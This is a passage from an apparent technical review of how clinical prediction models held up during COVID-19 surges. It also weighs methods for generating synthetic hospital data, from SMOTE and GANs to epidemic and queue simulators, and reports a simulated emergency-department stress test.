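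The large number of models makes this result look stronger than it is. The test patients from April and May are the same 2,251 people as in the earlier study, including the 22 who died. The very low p-values come from comparing each model's scores before and during the wave, so they show that the change was consistent across models for these patients but not that it would hold for others.

The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. The average AUPR was 0.12 on held-out patients from 2014 to 2019, rose to 0.22 in early 2020, when 49 patients died, and then fell to 0.07. Measured against the larger 2014 to 2019 group, the fall is about 40 percent instead of 69 percent. The Munich studies are reasonable evidence that prediction got worse in the first wave, but their estimates of how much it worsened are unreliable.

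### Diagnosing COVID-19 from blood tests

The blood-test study by Roland and colleagues measures changes within the pandemic, because nobody could train a model to diagnose COVID-19 before the disease existed. They trained six types of model on routine blood samples from Linz and put them through increasingly realistic tests. The results here are for XGBoost, which did best in the two stricter tests.

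| Test patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all patients, most of them from 2019 | 0.963 |
| Random sample of patients with a COVID-19 test in 2020 | 0.917 |
| Patients from November and December 2020, after training on data up to October | 0.814 |

The drop from 0.963 to 0.917 reflects a harder mix of patients and doesn't mean that the model had deteriorated. Few patients from 2019 resembled a COVID-19 case, so they were easy to classify, whereas doctors already suspected the disease in many of the patients they tested in 2020. The further drop to 0.814 is more serious because it comes from predicting later patients from earlier data. A hospital that relied on a random test split would have expected far better results than it got that winter.

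All six types of model did worse at each step. The reported p-value of 0.016 is the chance of six coin tosses all coming up heads. The models learned from the same patients, so their results are less independent than coin tosses, but the size of the drop is still hard to dismiss.

Roland and colleagues also simulated a hospital that tests its model each month and then uses it the next month. In most months the AUROC was lower than in the previous month's test, and in December the difference was significant. Even a test on recent patients could therefore overstate how well the model would perform the following month. Performance declined less for predictions of death among patients with COVID-19. The best model's AUROC was 0.881 with a random split and 0.857 when the test patients came later than the training patients.

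Other diagnostic tools were more stable. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Support Tool* followed a COVID-19 tool in 12 US hospitals and found AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.74 in each quarter, with no steady decline. But that discrimination is mediocre, and the blood-test model did better even in its worst test.

### When predicted risks and outcomes come apart

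A model's risk estimates can become less accurate even when it ranks patients about as well as before. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* tested predictions of death within 45 days on 1,618 patients from three pandemic waves in Barcelona. The AUROC was 0.837, 0.825 and 0.789 in the successive waves, differences small enough to be due to chance. Actual mortality stayed near 20 percent, but the average predicted risk rose from 18.1 percent in the first wave to 23.5 percent in the third. The third-wave average amounts to about 86 deaths among 366 patients, of whom 71 died.

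Precision can also change while a model's ability to find the right patients stays the same. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people to predict who will die or enter hospital within 90 days. With the top tenth of patients treated as high-risk, precision fell from 18.3 percent for scores from December 2016 to 14.3 percent for scores from December 2020.

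The outcome had meanwhile become rarer, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 percent of veterans. The score caught about 48 percent of these cases in both years. If a hospital always flags a tenth of its patients and always catches the same share of cases, precision has to fall in proportion to the number of cases:

precision = recall × outcome frequency / share of patients flagged

For 2020, this gives 0.48 × 0.03 / 0.10, or about 14 percent, so rarer outcomes explain nearly the whole decline. Even so, the researchers estimated that staff had about 18,000 more false positives to deal with than in 2016.

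The pandemic can't explain all of the drop in precision. It had already fallen from about 18.4 percent for the December 2018 scores to about 15.7 percent for the December 2019 scores. The researchers counted outcomes for the 2019 scores in March 2020, when COVID-19 had only begun to affect US hospitals.

Precision rises when the predicted outcome becomes more common. Andonov and colleagues describe a study by Duckworth and colleagues of a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. After the pandemic began, the model's AUROC fell but its AUPR rose, because hospitals were admitting a much larger share of patients.

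### Two German hospitals where little changed

The main contrary evidence comes from Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They built models of acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis for a community hospital and for a specialist heart and diabetes centre, using about 370,000 hospital stays in all. They trained the models on data ending in 2017 at the community hospital and 2018 at the heart centre, then tested them unchanged on every later year up to 2021.

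| Hospital and condition | AUROC 2019 | AUROC 2020 | AUROC 2021 | Alert rate 2019 | Alert rate 2020 | Alert rate 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, kidney injury | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.907 | 22.6% | 23.5% | 26.6% |
| Community, delirium | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.962 | 11.6% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Community, sepsis | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Heart centre, kidney injury | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 32.7% | 34.4% | 32.8% |
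| Heart centre, delirium | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.936 | 20.6% | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| Heart centre, sepsis | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

None of the AUROCs differed significantly between years. Net benefit, which credits correct alerts and penalises false ones, also did not change significantly at the thresholds that mattered to doctors. The heart centre's sepsis model missed fewer cases during the pandemic, without more false alarms.

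Calibration was less stable. The predicted risks of sepsis and delirium drifted from the observed frequencies at the community hospital, and those of sepsis drifted slightly at the heart centre. The kidney injury models stayed well calibrated at both. Kidney injury was much more common in the data, so the researchers removed some of the cases to test whether a smaller sample or a rarer outcome would produce the same drift, and it didn't. They suspect the labels caused the drift, because they identified kidney injury from laboratory values but sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, and hospitals can change how they use those codes.

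Sepsis alerts at the community hospital increased from 11.9 percent of stays in 2018 to 17.2 percent in 2021, even though sepsis was no more common. But the increase began before COVID-19, and the researchers link it to a growing number of observations in each patient's record. If they had compared only 2019 with 2021, they could easily have attributed the increase to the pandemic.

This is good evidence that a model can keep working through a pandemic year, though the study could have missed a short failure. If the kidney injury model's AUROC had dropped from 0.90 to 0.80 for six weeks and then recovered, the figure for the whole year would have fallen by only about 0.01. The difference between 2020 and 2021 at the community hospital was nearly that large but was not statistically significant.

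The researchers also scored each patient at the end of the stay, using all the information collected by then, whereas an early warning has to work with much less. Discharge codes don't record when sepsis began, so an alert counted as correct even if doctors had already started treatment. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, which developed the models, although the results include unfavourable findings on calibration and alerts.

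### Forecasting how full the emergency department will be

Besides estimating individual patients' risk, hospitals forecast the total number of patients in a department. In *Forecasting Emergency Department Capacity Constraints for COVID Isolation Beds*, Drysdale, Singh and Goldenberg (2020) predicted hourly patient numbers at a Toronto children's hospital up to a day ahead. They compared two methods on data from March to August 2020 and retrained both every night.

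One model was a lasso, a type of regression that discards less useful inputs, trained on all the data since June 2018. Its error increased in March, even though patient numbers fell and varied less from hour to hour, which should have made them easier to predict. Its forecasts were consistently too high, and it got worse at telling busy hours from quiet ones.

Gaussian process regression, which gives more weight to recent and similar hours, handled the change much better than the lasso. It explained about 85 percent of the variation when trained on one to three days of data, but about 65 percent when trained on one to two months. Both methods were retrained nightly, so the lasso probably struggled because it relied on old data.

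Leung, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Variations in Emergency Department Boarding*, studied waits of more than four hours at a Hong Kong emergency department. Compared with before the pandemic, these waits were less common in the first two waves and more common from the third wave on. They were most common between the fourth and fifth waves.

The most useful inputs changed too, so a forecaster built for one wave might lack the right inputs for another. Past waiting times combined with COVID-19 case counts gave the best forecasts when long waits took up a small part of the day, but past waiting times alone did better when long waits took up more of it. Between the fourth and fifth waves, information about local housing and residents also helped. Because the models were trained on data from the pandemic periods, the study doesn't show how a pre-pandemic model would have done.

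In *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Vural, Ozaydin and colleagues (2025) predicted the number of people in a US hospital's waiting room six hours ahead. They used data from 2019 to 2023 but left out the main pandemic period, January 2020 to May 2021. An average of 18 people were waiting, and the best model's predictions were off by an average of 4.19 people.

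| Actual number waiting | Hours in the dataset | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| All hours | 27,756 | 4.19 |
| 28 or more | 5,097 | 6.16 |
| 38 or more | 862 | 10.16 |
| 48 or more | 64 | 15.59 |

The errors for crowded hours are for the set of inputs that worked best in those conditions. The researchers describe them as a sign of robustness, but an error of nearly 16 people is large for a hospital deciding whether to call in more staff. That figure also rests on very little data, because they tested on 15 percent of the records, which would contain only about ten of the 64 most crowded hours if these were evenly spread.

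Most of the increase in error in the table is what we'd expect from picking out the most crowded hours after the fact, so it doesn't prove that the model stops working when the department is crowded. The best model explained about 56 percent of the variation in the number of people waiting. A well-calibrated forecast of that quality will, on average, cover about 56 percent of the distance between the usual number and an extreme one. If 50 people are waiting, 32 more than usual, the forecast will average about 36, which is 14 too low. These errors are still a real problem for the hospital, but extra training on crowded hours will help only if the inputs contain signs of the coming crowd that the model has missed.

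### Why some models held up

The timing of the predictions is one likely reason the results differed. The Munich models had to predict death using data from before the operation, while the two-hospital study used everything in the record at discharge. By then, test results and treatments may reveal a great deal about the outcome, even if the mix of patients has changed.

How well a model holds up also depends on the outcome it predicts. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* tested a model that predicts death within a year of a lung cancer diagnosis. The model had an AUROC of 0.840 on later patients and stayed well calibrated in the COVID-19 era. An advanced tumour remains dangerous during an outbreak, whereas a new disease can become a common cause of fever, breathing problems and abnormal blood tests. But the patients came from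 a cancer registry, and many may never have been in an overloaded hospital.

The choice of algorithm probably mattered less. In the study by Andonov and colleagues, the neural network's AUROC varied more than XGBoost's, but every type of model in the later Munich study lost discrimination in the first wave. All these explanations are tentative because the studies differ in their patients, outcomes, test periods and scoring methods. A fair comparison would test several kinds of model on the same patients, week by week.

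### What before-and-after comparisons cannot show

Models also get worse without an outbreak. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* followed a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms than expected from its original performance. A comparison of 2010 with 2020 would have counted this slow decline as part of the pandemic's effect.

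The Munich data can mislead in a similar way. Doctors there grade patients' general health before surgery from 1 to 5, with higher grades for sicker patients. Most of the increase in the share of grade 3 patients came before the first wave. Andonov and colleagues found grade 3 in 19.9 percent of graded patients before the pandemic and 26.2 percent in the first wave, which suggests a sudden change, but figures from Kagerbauer and colleagues show that the share had already reached 25.2 percent in January to March 2020.

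In spring 2020, hospitals had different patients, a new disease, new testing rules and reorganised staff all at once. Even a well-timed comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, so the designer of a synthetic data generator can't tell from a fall in AUROC which of them to simulate.

The arrival of COVID-19 was also a poor test of how models perform in overcrowded hospitals. The 24 hospitals with the Epic alert had lost a third of their patients, and the Munich hospital's eligible surgical cases fell from about 1,600 a month in early 2020 to 1,100 in the first wave. The US hospital in the waiting-room study normally had about 794 inpatients, but it had only 409 on some days in the period excluded from the study. Many of the remaining patients were sicker, and some wards were under great pressure, but none of the patient-level studies measured accuracy separately for overcrowded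 wards. The failures seen in 2020 may therefore have been due to the change in patients rather than overcrowding, and the models that kept working may never have been tested during a shortage of beds or staff.

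## Ways to generate data for a surge that has not happened

COVID-19 left hospitals with records of one kind of surge. The next surge may involve a different disease, or the overcrowding that many hospitals avoided in spring 2020. Premise 2 requires a generator that can produce data for that surge before it happens. Whether a generator can do this depends mostly on where its information comes from.

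*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) considers the general case of a developer who has some training records and wants a model that works on a particular group of target patients. The synthetic data generator draws on a source, which may be those same records, another hospital's data, an existing AI model or expert knowledge. We can expect the synthetic data to help only if the source contains information about the target patients that the training records lack.

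### Resampling and interpolation

The simplest method is to copy old records in new proportions. If a hospital had 30 very crowded days in ten years, a developer can include each day's records 20 times in the training data. This is a form of importance weighting. It doesn't create impossible patients, because every record is copied from a real one, but it also can't add kinds of patients that are missing from the original records.

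SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) does create new records. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, trace it to a 2002 paper on data in which the outcome of interest is rare, and count more than 34,000 works that cite that paper. The method picks a random patient from the rare group, finds the five most similar patients in the same group, and picks one of those at random. It then places a new patient somewhere on the straight line between the two:

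x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ a random number between 0 and 1

Suppose both patients died, one with a breathing rate of 24 and an oxygen saturation of 92 percent, and the other with 32 and 84 percent. With λ = 0.25, the new patient has a breathing rate of 26 and a saturation of 90 percent. The new record is also labeled "died", although nobody has checked whether patients with those values usually die.

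Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) prove in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that SMOTE only generates points within the convex hull of the rare group, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all its members. Suppose one patient had a blood pressure of 60 and a heart rate of 100, and another had 120 and 180. From these two, SMOTE could generate a patient with 90 and 140, but not one with a blood pressure of 60 and a heart rate of 180, even though both values are in the records. Pias and colleagues built their test cases from dangerous combinations of this sort.

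Sakho and colleagues also show that new records become rarer towards the edge of the group's range, where the most extreme patients are. With the default of five neighbours and a large group, the affected region is tiny, but the new records are nearly copies of old ones. Using more neighbours makes the new records more varied but widens the region where they are rare.

Some variants let λ go below 0 or above 1, which places the new patient beyond one of the two originals. In the example, λ = 1.5 gives a breathing rate of 36 and a saturation of 80 percent, which is a plausible sicker patient, but λ = −1.5 gives an impossible saturation of 104 percent. The method has no rule for how far λ can go before the new patients become unrealistic.

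Adding many synthetic deaths also raises the death rate in the training data. Suppose a developer raises it from 2 to 50 percent. A patient whose true risk is 10 percent then gets a predicted risk of about 84 percent, by the same Bayes correction that adjusts for label shift. Intharah and colleagues report that independent studies have found this kind of miscalibration. The higher risk would be right only if the surge made deaths that much more common and changed nothing else.

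### Generators that learn from records

A learned generator estimates the probability distribution of whole records and draws new ones from it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network turns random numbers z into records G(z), while another, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(x) that a record x is real. Gu and colleagues give the standard training objective:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

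Training the discriminator raises this quantity by separating real records from synthetic ones, and training the generator lowers it by making the two harder to separate.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each record into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the record from them. Training keeps these numbers close to a standard bell curve, so developers can draw random numbers from that curve and decode them into new patient records. In training a diffusion model, noise is added to real records in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. To generate a new record, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

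All of these have conditional versions, which generate records for a requested group, such as women over 80 with heart failure. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* (Bing, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) used one for groups that were rare in intensive-care data but present in it. A hospital could request more influenza patients on crowded days if its records include some and show how crowded the hospital was. For a disease with no records, a developer could add an input, but the network would have no training examples from which to learn that input's effect.

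Learned generators can also omit diagnoses that appear in the real records. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation*, trained five generators on Boston intensive-care patients with 6,955 different diagnosis codes, then generated 10,000 patients with each. HALO's synthetic patients included the most real codes, 55 percent, and CorGAN's the fewest, 21 percent. The loss barely showed in HALO's overall score, an R² of 0.95 between real and synthetic code frequencies, because common codes dominate that score.

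Part of the gap comes from the sample size. If only one of the roughly 46,500 real patients had a code, a random sample of 10,000 of them would include it only about a fifth of the time. But the rare codes that did appear also had the wrong frequencies, and a surge may suddenly make rare diagnoses common.

A frequent cause in GANs is mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of record that the discriminator accepts. Diffusion models avoid this, according to Gu and colleagues. However, *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes that they can perform poorly when each visit's record is mostly empty, as hospital records often are.

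### Extending the tail

Generating a day busier than any on record requires extrapolation, which is much harder for flexible models than interpolating a new patient between two known ones. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that neural networks assume almost nothing about how the data arose. This helps where data are plentiful but leads to arbitrary behaviour where there are none. Any claim about a range with no data therefore needs an extra assumption.

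Extreme value theory supplies a fairly mild one. Above a high enough threshold, the tails of most familiar distributions have nearly the same form, much as averages of many different quantities tend towards a bell curve. This form is the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > μ) = (1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here μ is the threshold, σ sets the typical distance above it, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is positive, very large values stay fairly likely. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − μ)/σ) and very large values are much less likely. When ξ is negative, no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ.

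Suppose an emergency department has a threshold of 300 arrivals a day and σ is 20. The table gives the chance that a day above 300 also exceeds a higher number.

| Tail shape | Above 400 arrivals | Above 500 arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.2 | 3.1% | 0.41% |
| ξ = 0 | 0.7% | 0.0045% |
| ξ = −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The assumed shape parameter, ξ, affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If 5 percent of days exceed 300, a day above 500 comes about once in 13 years with ξ = 0.2 and once in 1,200 years with ξ = 0. With ξ = −0.2, even a day above 400 is impossible.

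Developers can estimate ξ only from the days above the threshold, about 180 in ten years. If the true value were 0.2 and the days were independent, the estimate would typically fall between about 0.03 and 0.37, so the estimated chance of exceeding 400 would range from 1 to 6 percent. Busy days come in clusters, so the real uncertainty is larger.

An ordinary GAN also has a built-in assumption about the tail, usually one its developers did not choose. Engelke and colleagues cite proofs that a GAN fed bell-curve noise produces only light tails, and one fed uniform noise produces only values within fixed limits. *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) attributes this to the network's limited slope, which lets it stretch the noise by a constant factor but not turn a light tail into a heavy one. *Pareto GAN* (2021) therefore estimates the tail shape from the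 data and feeds the network noise with a matching tail.

### How ExGAN generates extremes

*ExGAN* (Bhatia, Jain and Hooi, 2020) uses the Pareto formula in a four-step method to generate maps of extreme daily rainfall in the United States.

1. The user chooses a measure of extremeness, here the total rainfall on a map, and a probability τ. Setting τ to 0.001 requests a day so wet that only one day in 1,000 is wetter.
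2. A GAN learns from all the days. The program drops the driest quarter of the real maps and fills the gap with the wettest maps the GAN can produce. It repeats this ten times, training the GAN further on the new mixture each time.
3. The program fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the rainfall totals in the final mixture. The mixture represents only the wettest 5.6 percent of days (0.75 to the power of 10), so a probability of 0.001 among all days becomes 0.001/0.056, or about 0.018, in the mixture. Inverting the Pareto formula turns this probability into a rainfall total.
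4. Another GAN receives a rainfall total as an extra input and learns to draw maps with that total. Its training penalises the relative difference between the requested and the actual rainfall. The user then enters the total from the previous step.

The inversion makes the generated data depend on the Pareto assumption. In the emergency department example, suppose a developer requests a day that only one in 32 days with more than 300 arrivals would exceed. The inversion gives 400 arrivals if ξ is 0.2 and 369 if ξ is 0.

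Bhatia and colleagues trained ExGAN on rainfall from 2010 to 2016 and compared its output with the wettest days from 2017 to 2020. Its maps missed the requested totals by about 3 percent on average and resembled the real wet days more closely than an ordinary GAN's maps did. ExGAN produced 100 maps in two thousandths of a second, while the ordinary GAN produced no suitable maps in an hour at τ = 0.001.

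Those are good results for moderately rare events, but the evidence is weaker for more extreme ones. Seven years have about 2,557 days, so only around 144 of the training maps in the last round were real, and earlier versions of the GAN had generated the rest. The paper also shows maps for τ = 0.0001, a day that should come once in 27 years, but its dataset covers less than eleven years. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantees.

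A hospital version would generate whole days of arrivals and use the number of patients as its measure. It could produce a day with 400 arrivals, but the patients would resemble those on the busiest days in the records, perhaps mostly influenza patients. This limit comes from the theory, because Engelke and colleagues treat extreme cases as rare draws from the same distribution as the training data, and a new pathogen changes that distribution.

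Even for a familiar disease, a generator can have the right tail for each quantity and still combine the quantities wrongly. Suppose arrivals and the need for ventilators each exceed their 99th percentile on one day in 100. If the two are independent, both happen together on one day in 10,000, but if they always coincide, it is one day in 100. No single formula covers all the ways extremes can occur together.

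### The objection from new diseases

A generator fitted only to ordinary records contains no information about what a new disease does. Kulynych and colleagues use the term "bootstrapped augmentation" for generating extra training data from the training data itself. They accept that it can smooth a model's predictions a little, but argue that it cannot systematically correct for differences between training patients and target patients.

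In the earlier fever example, if a developer prepares for the virus by asking a generator for 300 more patients with fever, the generator will label about 90 of them "sepsis", because 30 percent of the old feverish patients had it. None of them should have that label. Even a generator that reproduced the old data perfectly would make this error. The developer now has four times as many feverish patients to train on, but the model's predictions are no better than before.

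This objection rules out relying on resampling, SMOTE, learned generators or fitted tails alone to prepare for a new disease. It matters much less for a bad influenza season, where the main need is to change the proportions of existing records.

A generator can draw on other sources. Kulynych and colleagues describe a study in which a diffusion model helped diagnostic models work in new hospitals. The diffusion model had learned from outside image collections, including images without diagnoses from the hospitals where the diagnostic models would be used. For a future surge, the outside information has to come from people who know how diseases spread, how hospitals work or what illness does to the body.

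However, outside knowledge can be wrong, and checking it requires data from target patients. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a few hundred patients may be enough to test a model that would need thousands to train, but nobody has even a few hundred before a surge.

### Simulating how a surge develops

*Synthetic data in rheumatology* (Venerito, Morrone and colleagues, 2026) describes rule-based simulators as models that generate data from rules about a disease instead of learning from data. The review covers healthcare generally. Of its 97 studies of generation methods, 11 used such simulators, 27 used GANs and 23 used language models. Another 37 studies concerned digital twins and virtual patients, some of which also simulate biology.

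A compartmental model divides a population into groups, such as people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and calculates how many move between them each day. If S people are susceptible and I are infected in a population of N, the simplest version is:

new infections per day = β × S × I / N

recoveries per day = γ × I

At the start, each infected person infects β/γ others. Suppose a town has 500,000 people without immunity, infections last five days, and 1 percent of infected people need hospital care. If each person at first infects 1.5 others, about 63 people a day need a hospital when the number of infected people peaks. If each infects two others, about 153 do. The equations can therefore produce a surge larger than any on record, but its size depends on numbers the developers supply. The model also leaves out the changes in people's behaviour that are likely as hospitals fill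 up.

Agent-based models, such as the simulated emergency department of Delos Reyes and colleagues, follow individuals instead of groups, so they can represent queues. Simulation works best for queues because their behaviour at high load follows largely from arithmetic.

A developer can use a clinic's records to calculate delays at arrival rates the clinic has never had. Suppose a clinic has never had more than 11 arrivals an hour and can treat 12 patients an hour, one at a time, with arrivals and treatment times both varying randomly. A standard formula gives the average time from arrival to the end of treatment as 1/(12 − arrivals per hour) hours. That is 30 minutes with 10 arrivals an hour and 60 minutes with 11. With 11.5 arrivals, the formula gives 120 minutes, whereas a straight line through the first two points would give 75. With 15 arrivals, the queue keeps growing by an average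 of three patients an hour, or 24 over an eight-hour shift.

Weather forecasting offers some support for relying on mechanisms. Engelke and colleagues cite studies in which physical models coped better than data-driven AI models with record-breaking weather. This support is limited because hospital staff change what they do in a crisis, whereas air obeys the same laws in a storm. The hospital in the 2019 dengue outbreak added staff and space, so a simulator with a fixed capacity would have overestimated its waiting times. Exhausted staff may also work more slowly, which would push the error the other way.

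Simulating the patients' bodies is harder. Bing and colleagues note that mathematical models of systems such as the heart and circulation require a detailed understanding of the physiology, and become difficult to use when several systems interact. A simulator may therefore estimate waiting times reasonably well but be of little use for predicting blood test results.

### Changing one mechanism in a causal model

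A causal model represents each variable as a function of its direct causes plus random variation. For severely ill patients, the number of free beds might affect who gets intensive care, and intensive care might affect who survives. To generate surge data, developers replace one function and keep the others unchanged.

Suppose 20 percent of severely ill patients die with intensive care and 50 percent die without it. Normally 95 percent get a bed, so 21.5 percent die overall. If a surge cuts that share to 50 percent and nothing else changes, 35 percent die. The hospital may never have had a month like that, but it can calculate this death rate from its own records and an assumed share of patients who get a bed.

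The calculation is right only if the lack of a bed causes the difference in deaths. In ordinary times, doctors may withhold intensive care mainly from patients who are too ill to benefit. If patients turned away in a surge typically had a 35 percent risk of dying, overall mortality would be 27.5 percent instead of the calculated 35 percent. A conditional GAN used to generate patients without intensive care would reproduce the same misleading group. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look for occasions when chance determined who got a bed, such as nights when the unit happened to be full.

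The other functions may also change. If each intensive-care nurse has to look after twice as many patients, the 20 percent death rate will probably rise. For a new disease, developers would also have to replace the functions that link infection to symptoms and death, and they couldn't estimate the new ones from old records.

### Patient records from written scenarios

Language models can let clinicians describe the synthetic patients they want in ordinary words. *InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A language model converts the clinician's request into a list of features and values, a program checks the format and ranges, and the clinician confirms the result. A separate VAE or diffusion model then keeps the chosen values fixed and fills in the rest of the record, for one moment or over time.

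The language model only translates the clinician's request. Any details the clinician leaves out come from patterns in data from 874 patients at two US university hospitals. The 35 features cover vital signs, ventilation, laboratory tests and sedation, so a clinician can't ask for an overcrowded ward. The researchers also filled every gap in the training data with the patient's last measurement or the typical value, so the generated records can't show which tests busy staff would skip. The generator of Bing and colleagues does reproduce patterns of missing values.

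Clinicians rated the generated patients as plausible and consistent with the requests. This supports using the method to build test cases of known severe illness, but it isn't evidence about surges, because when a clinician specifies a new combination of symptoms, the generator still fills in everything else using relationships from past patients.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, use no real patient records at all as input. Their system starts with a disease and builds each patient in four stages:

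1. A language model turns medical reference material into a standard outline of the disease.
2. The program draws the patient's age, sex, living conditions and habits according to published frequencies, and rejects impossible combinations.
3. The language model writes the course of the symptoms, within rules about timing and cause.
4. It adds examination and test results with specific numbers.

At each stage, the system automatically checks for errors such as impossible dates or values and rewrites any part that fails. Lai and colleagues used this method to produce 60,000 records covering 98 diseases.

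Of the systems here, this one comes closest to generating patients with a disease that doesn't exist yet, since somebody could write an outline for an imaginary virus and the system would expand it into detailed records. But its consistency checks could make those records less realistic. Many COVID-19 patients had dangerously low oxygen without feeling short of breath, and a check based on the medical knowledge of 2019 might have rejected records of these patients.

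Other teams add medical knowledge to a generator that still learns from records. *RareGraph-Synth* (2025) guides a diffusion model with a network of 8.1 million links between diseases, genes, symptoms and drugs. This should help with rare diseases that researchers already understand, but a new disease has no links until somebody studies it.

### Comparing the generators

Each method changes some things and holds others fixed, and the fixed parts are where a real surge could prove it wrong.

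| Method | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | How often each old record appears | The records and their outcomes | Surge patients with no match in the old records, or with different risks |
| SMOTE | The position between two similar patients | The outcome they share | Real patients between the two who have a different outcome |
| Conditional GAN, VAE or diffusion model | The mix of patient groups | How features and outcomes relate within each group | A familiar group whose outcomes change in the surge |
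| ExGAN and other tail methods | The size of the event | The tail shape and the patterns of the most extreme recorded days | Record days that come far more often than the tail allows, or bring different patients |
| Compartmental model | How fast the disease spreads and how many people need care | The rules for infection and recovery | Case counts that no reasonable settings can reproduce |
| Agent-based model | Arrivals, staff, beds and test times | The rules that patients and staff follow | Different waits or decisions in a real hospital under the same load |
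| Causal model with a changed mechanism | One mechanism, such as access to beds | All the other mechanisms | A change in a relationship that was supposed to stay the same |
| InterGenEHR+ | The values a clinician specifies | The relationships among 874 ECMO patients' features | Patients with the specified values whose other features differ |
| Patient-Zero | The disease outline and the patient's background | Medical rules and published frequencies | Real patients who break the rules |

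Hospitals can test some of these assumptions before a surge. They could withhold data from their ten busiest days from the developers, then check whether a simulator predicts the waiting times on those days. A simulator that fails this test is unlikely to do better in a pandemic. Passing would be evidence that it models crowding well, but not that it can model the effects of a new disease.

Developers can also combine methods. A compartmental model could supply the number of arrivals, resampled records could supply patients who have familiar illnesses, and an agent-based model could simulate the queues. That combination makes premise 2 fairly credible for a surge of a known disease. For a new disease, the effect on patients is still unknown, so the best available option is to generate many versions of the disease and hope that the real one falls among them.

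Covering the possibilities takes many simulated outbreaks. Five settings for each of ten unknown quantities give almost ten million combinations. The simulated outbreaks can also contradict each other. Suppose feverish 30-year-olds have a 2 percent risk of death in half of them and a 10 percent risk in the other half. If the model's inputs don't distinguish the two kinds of outbreak, it will learn a risk of 6 percent, which is wrong for both. Adding the hospital's recent death rate as an input might fix this, but only after the first patients' outcomes are known.

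## Testing clinical models on synthetic surges

Developers can learn from a stress test even if the synthetic data are too crude to train on. The most direct test for overcrowding uses Delos Reyes and colleagues' simulated emergency department.

### Building the simulated department

All three types of model in the study predict whether a patient will stay longer than the official four-hour target in Australia and the UK. Two of them, random forests and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees, and the third, a multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. At the Boston hospital, 74 percent of patients stayed longer than four hours, so a "long stay" was normal there.

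The simulator takes its patients from the records held back from training:

1. The program generates arrivals at random, at an hourly rate set for the scenario.
2. For each arrival, it draws an urgency level and a destination (home, a ward or intensive care) at their usual frequencies. It then picks a real patient who matches both and copies that person's age, vital signs, complaint and medical history.
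3. The simulated patient waits for a bed, with more urgent patients going first.
4. The patient goes through the same sequence of checks, medicines, tests and scans as the real one, and waits whenever staff or equipment are busy.
5. The program adds up the waiting and treatment times to get the length of stay.

Hospital records show when each activity happened but don't separate waiting from treatment. The researchers assumed that any unusually long gap contained a wait, and counted the time beyond a cutoff as waiting. Suppose a blood test usually comes 30 minutes after the previous step, with a typical deviation of 10 minutes. The cutoff is then about 74 minutes, so a recorded gap of two hours becomes 74 minutes of treatment and 46 minutes of waiting. This rule can misclassify time, since a complicated patient may really need two hours of care, and a half-hour wait may fall below the cutoff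 and count as treatment. These errors could distort the delays in a simulated surge even if the simulator reproduces ordinary days well.

The simulation reproduces real stays well on average. In 1,000 runs at ordinary load, 75 percent of simulated patients had long stays. The match was looser for individual patients. The range of simulated stays included the real one for 79 percent of patients overall, but for only 63 percent in the second-most urgent group. The three models had almost the same precision and recall on simulated patients at ordinary load as on real ones, so any drop in performance in the surge scenarios is unlikely to come just from switching to artificial data.

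### Results of the simulated surges

Each simulated incident lasted four days, and the researchers ran every scenario 1,000 times. The table gives the results for gradient boosting, which missed the fewest long stays.

| Scenario | Median stay (hours) | Stays over 4 hours | Precision | Recall | Missed long stays per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 5.81 | 75% | 0.79 | 0.95 | 4.1 |
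| 10% more arrivals | 6.74 | 81% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 6.2 |
| 20% more arrivals | 9.07 | 87% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 8.0 |
| 10% fewer clinicians | 6.30 | 78% | 0.82 | 0.94 | 5.0 |
| 20% fewer clinicians | 8.72 | 88% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 7.2 |
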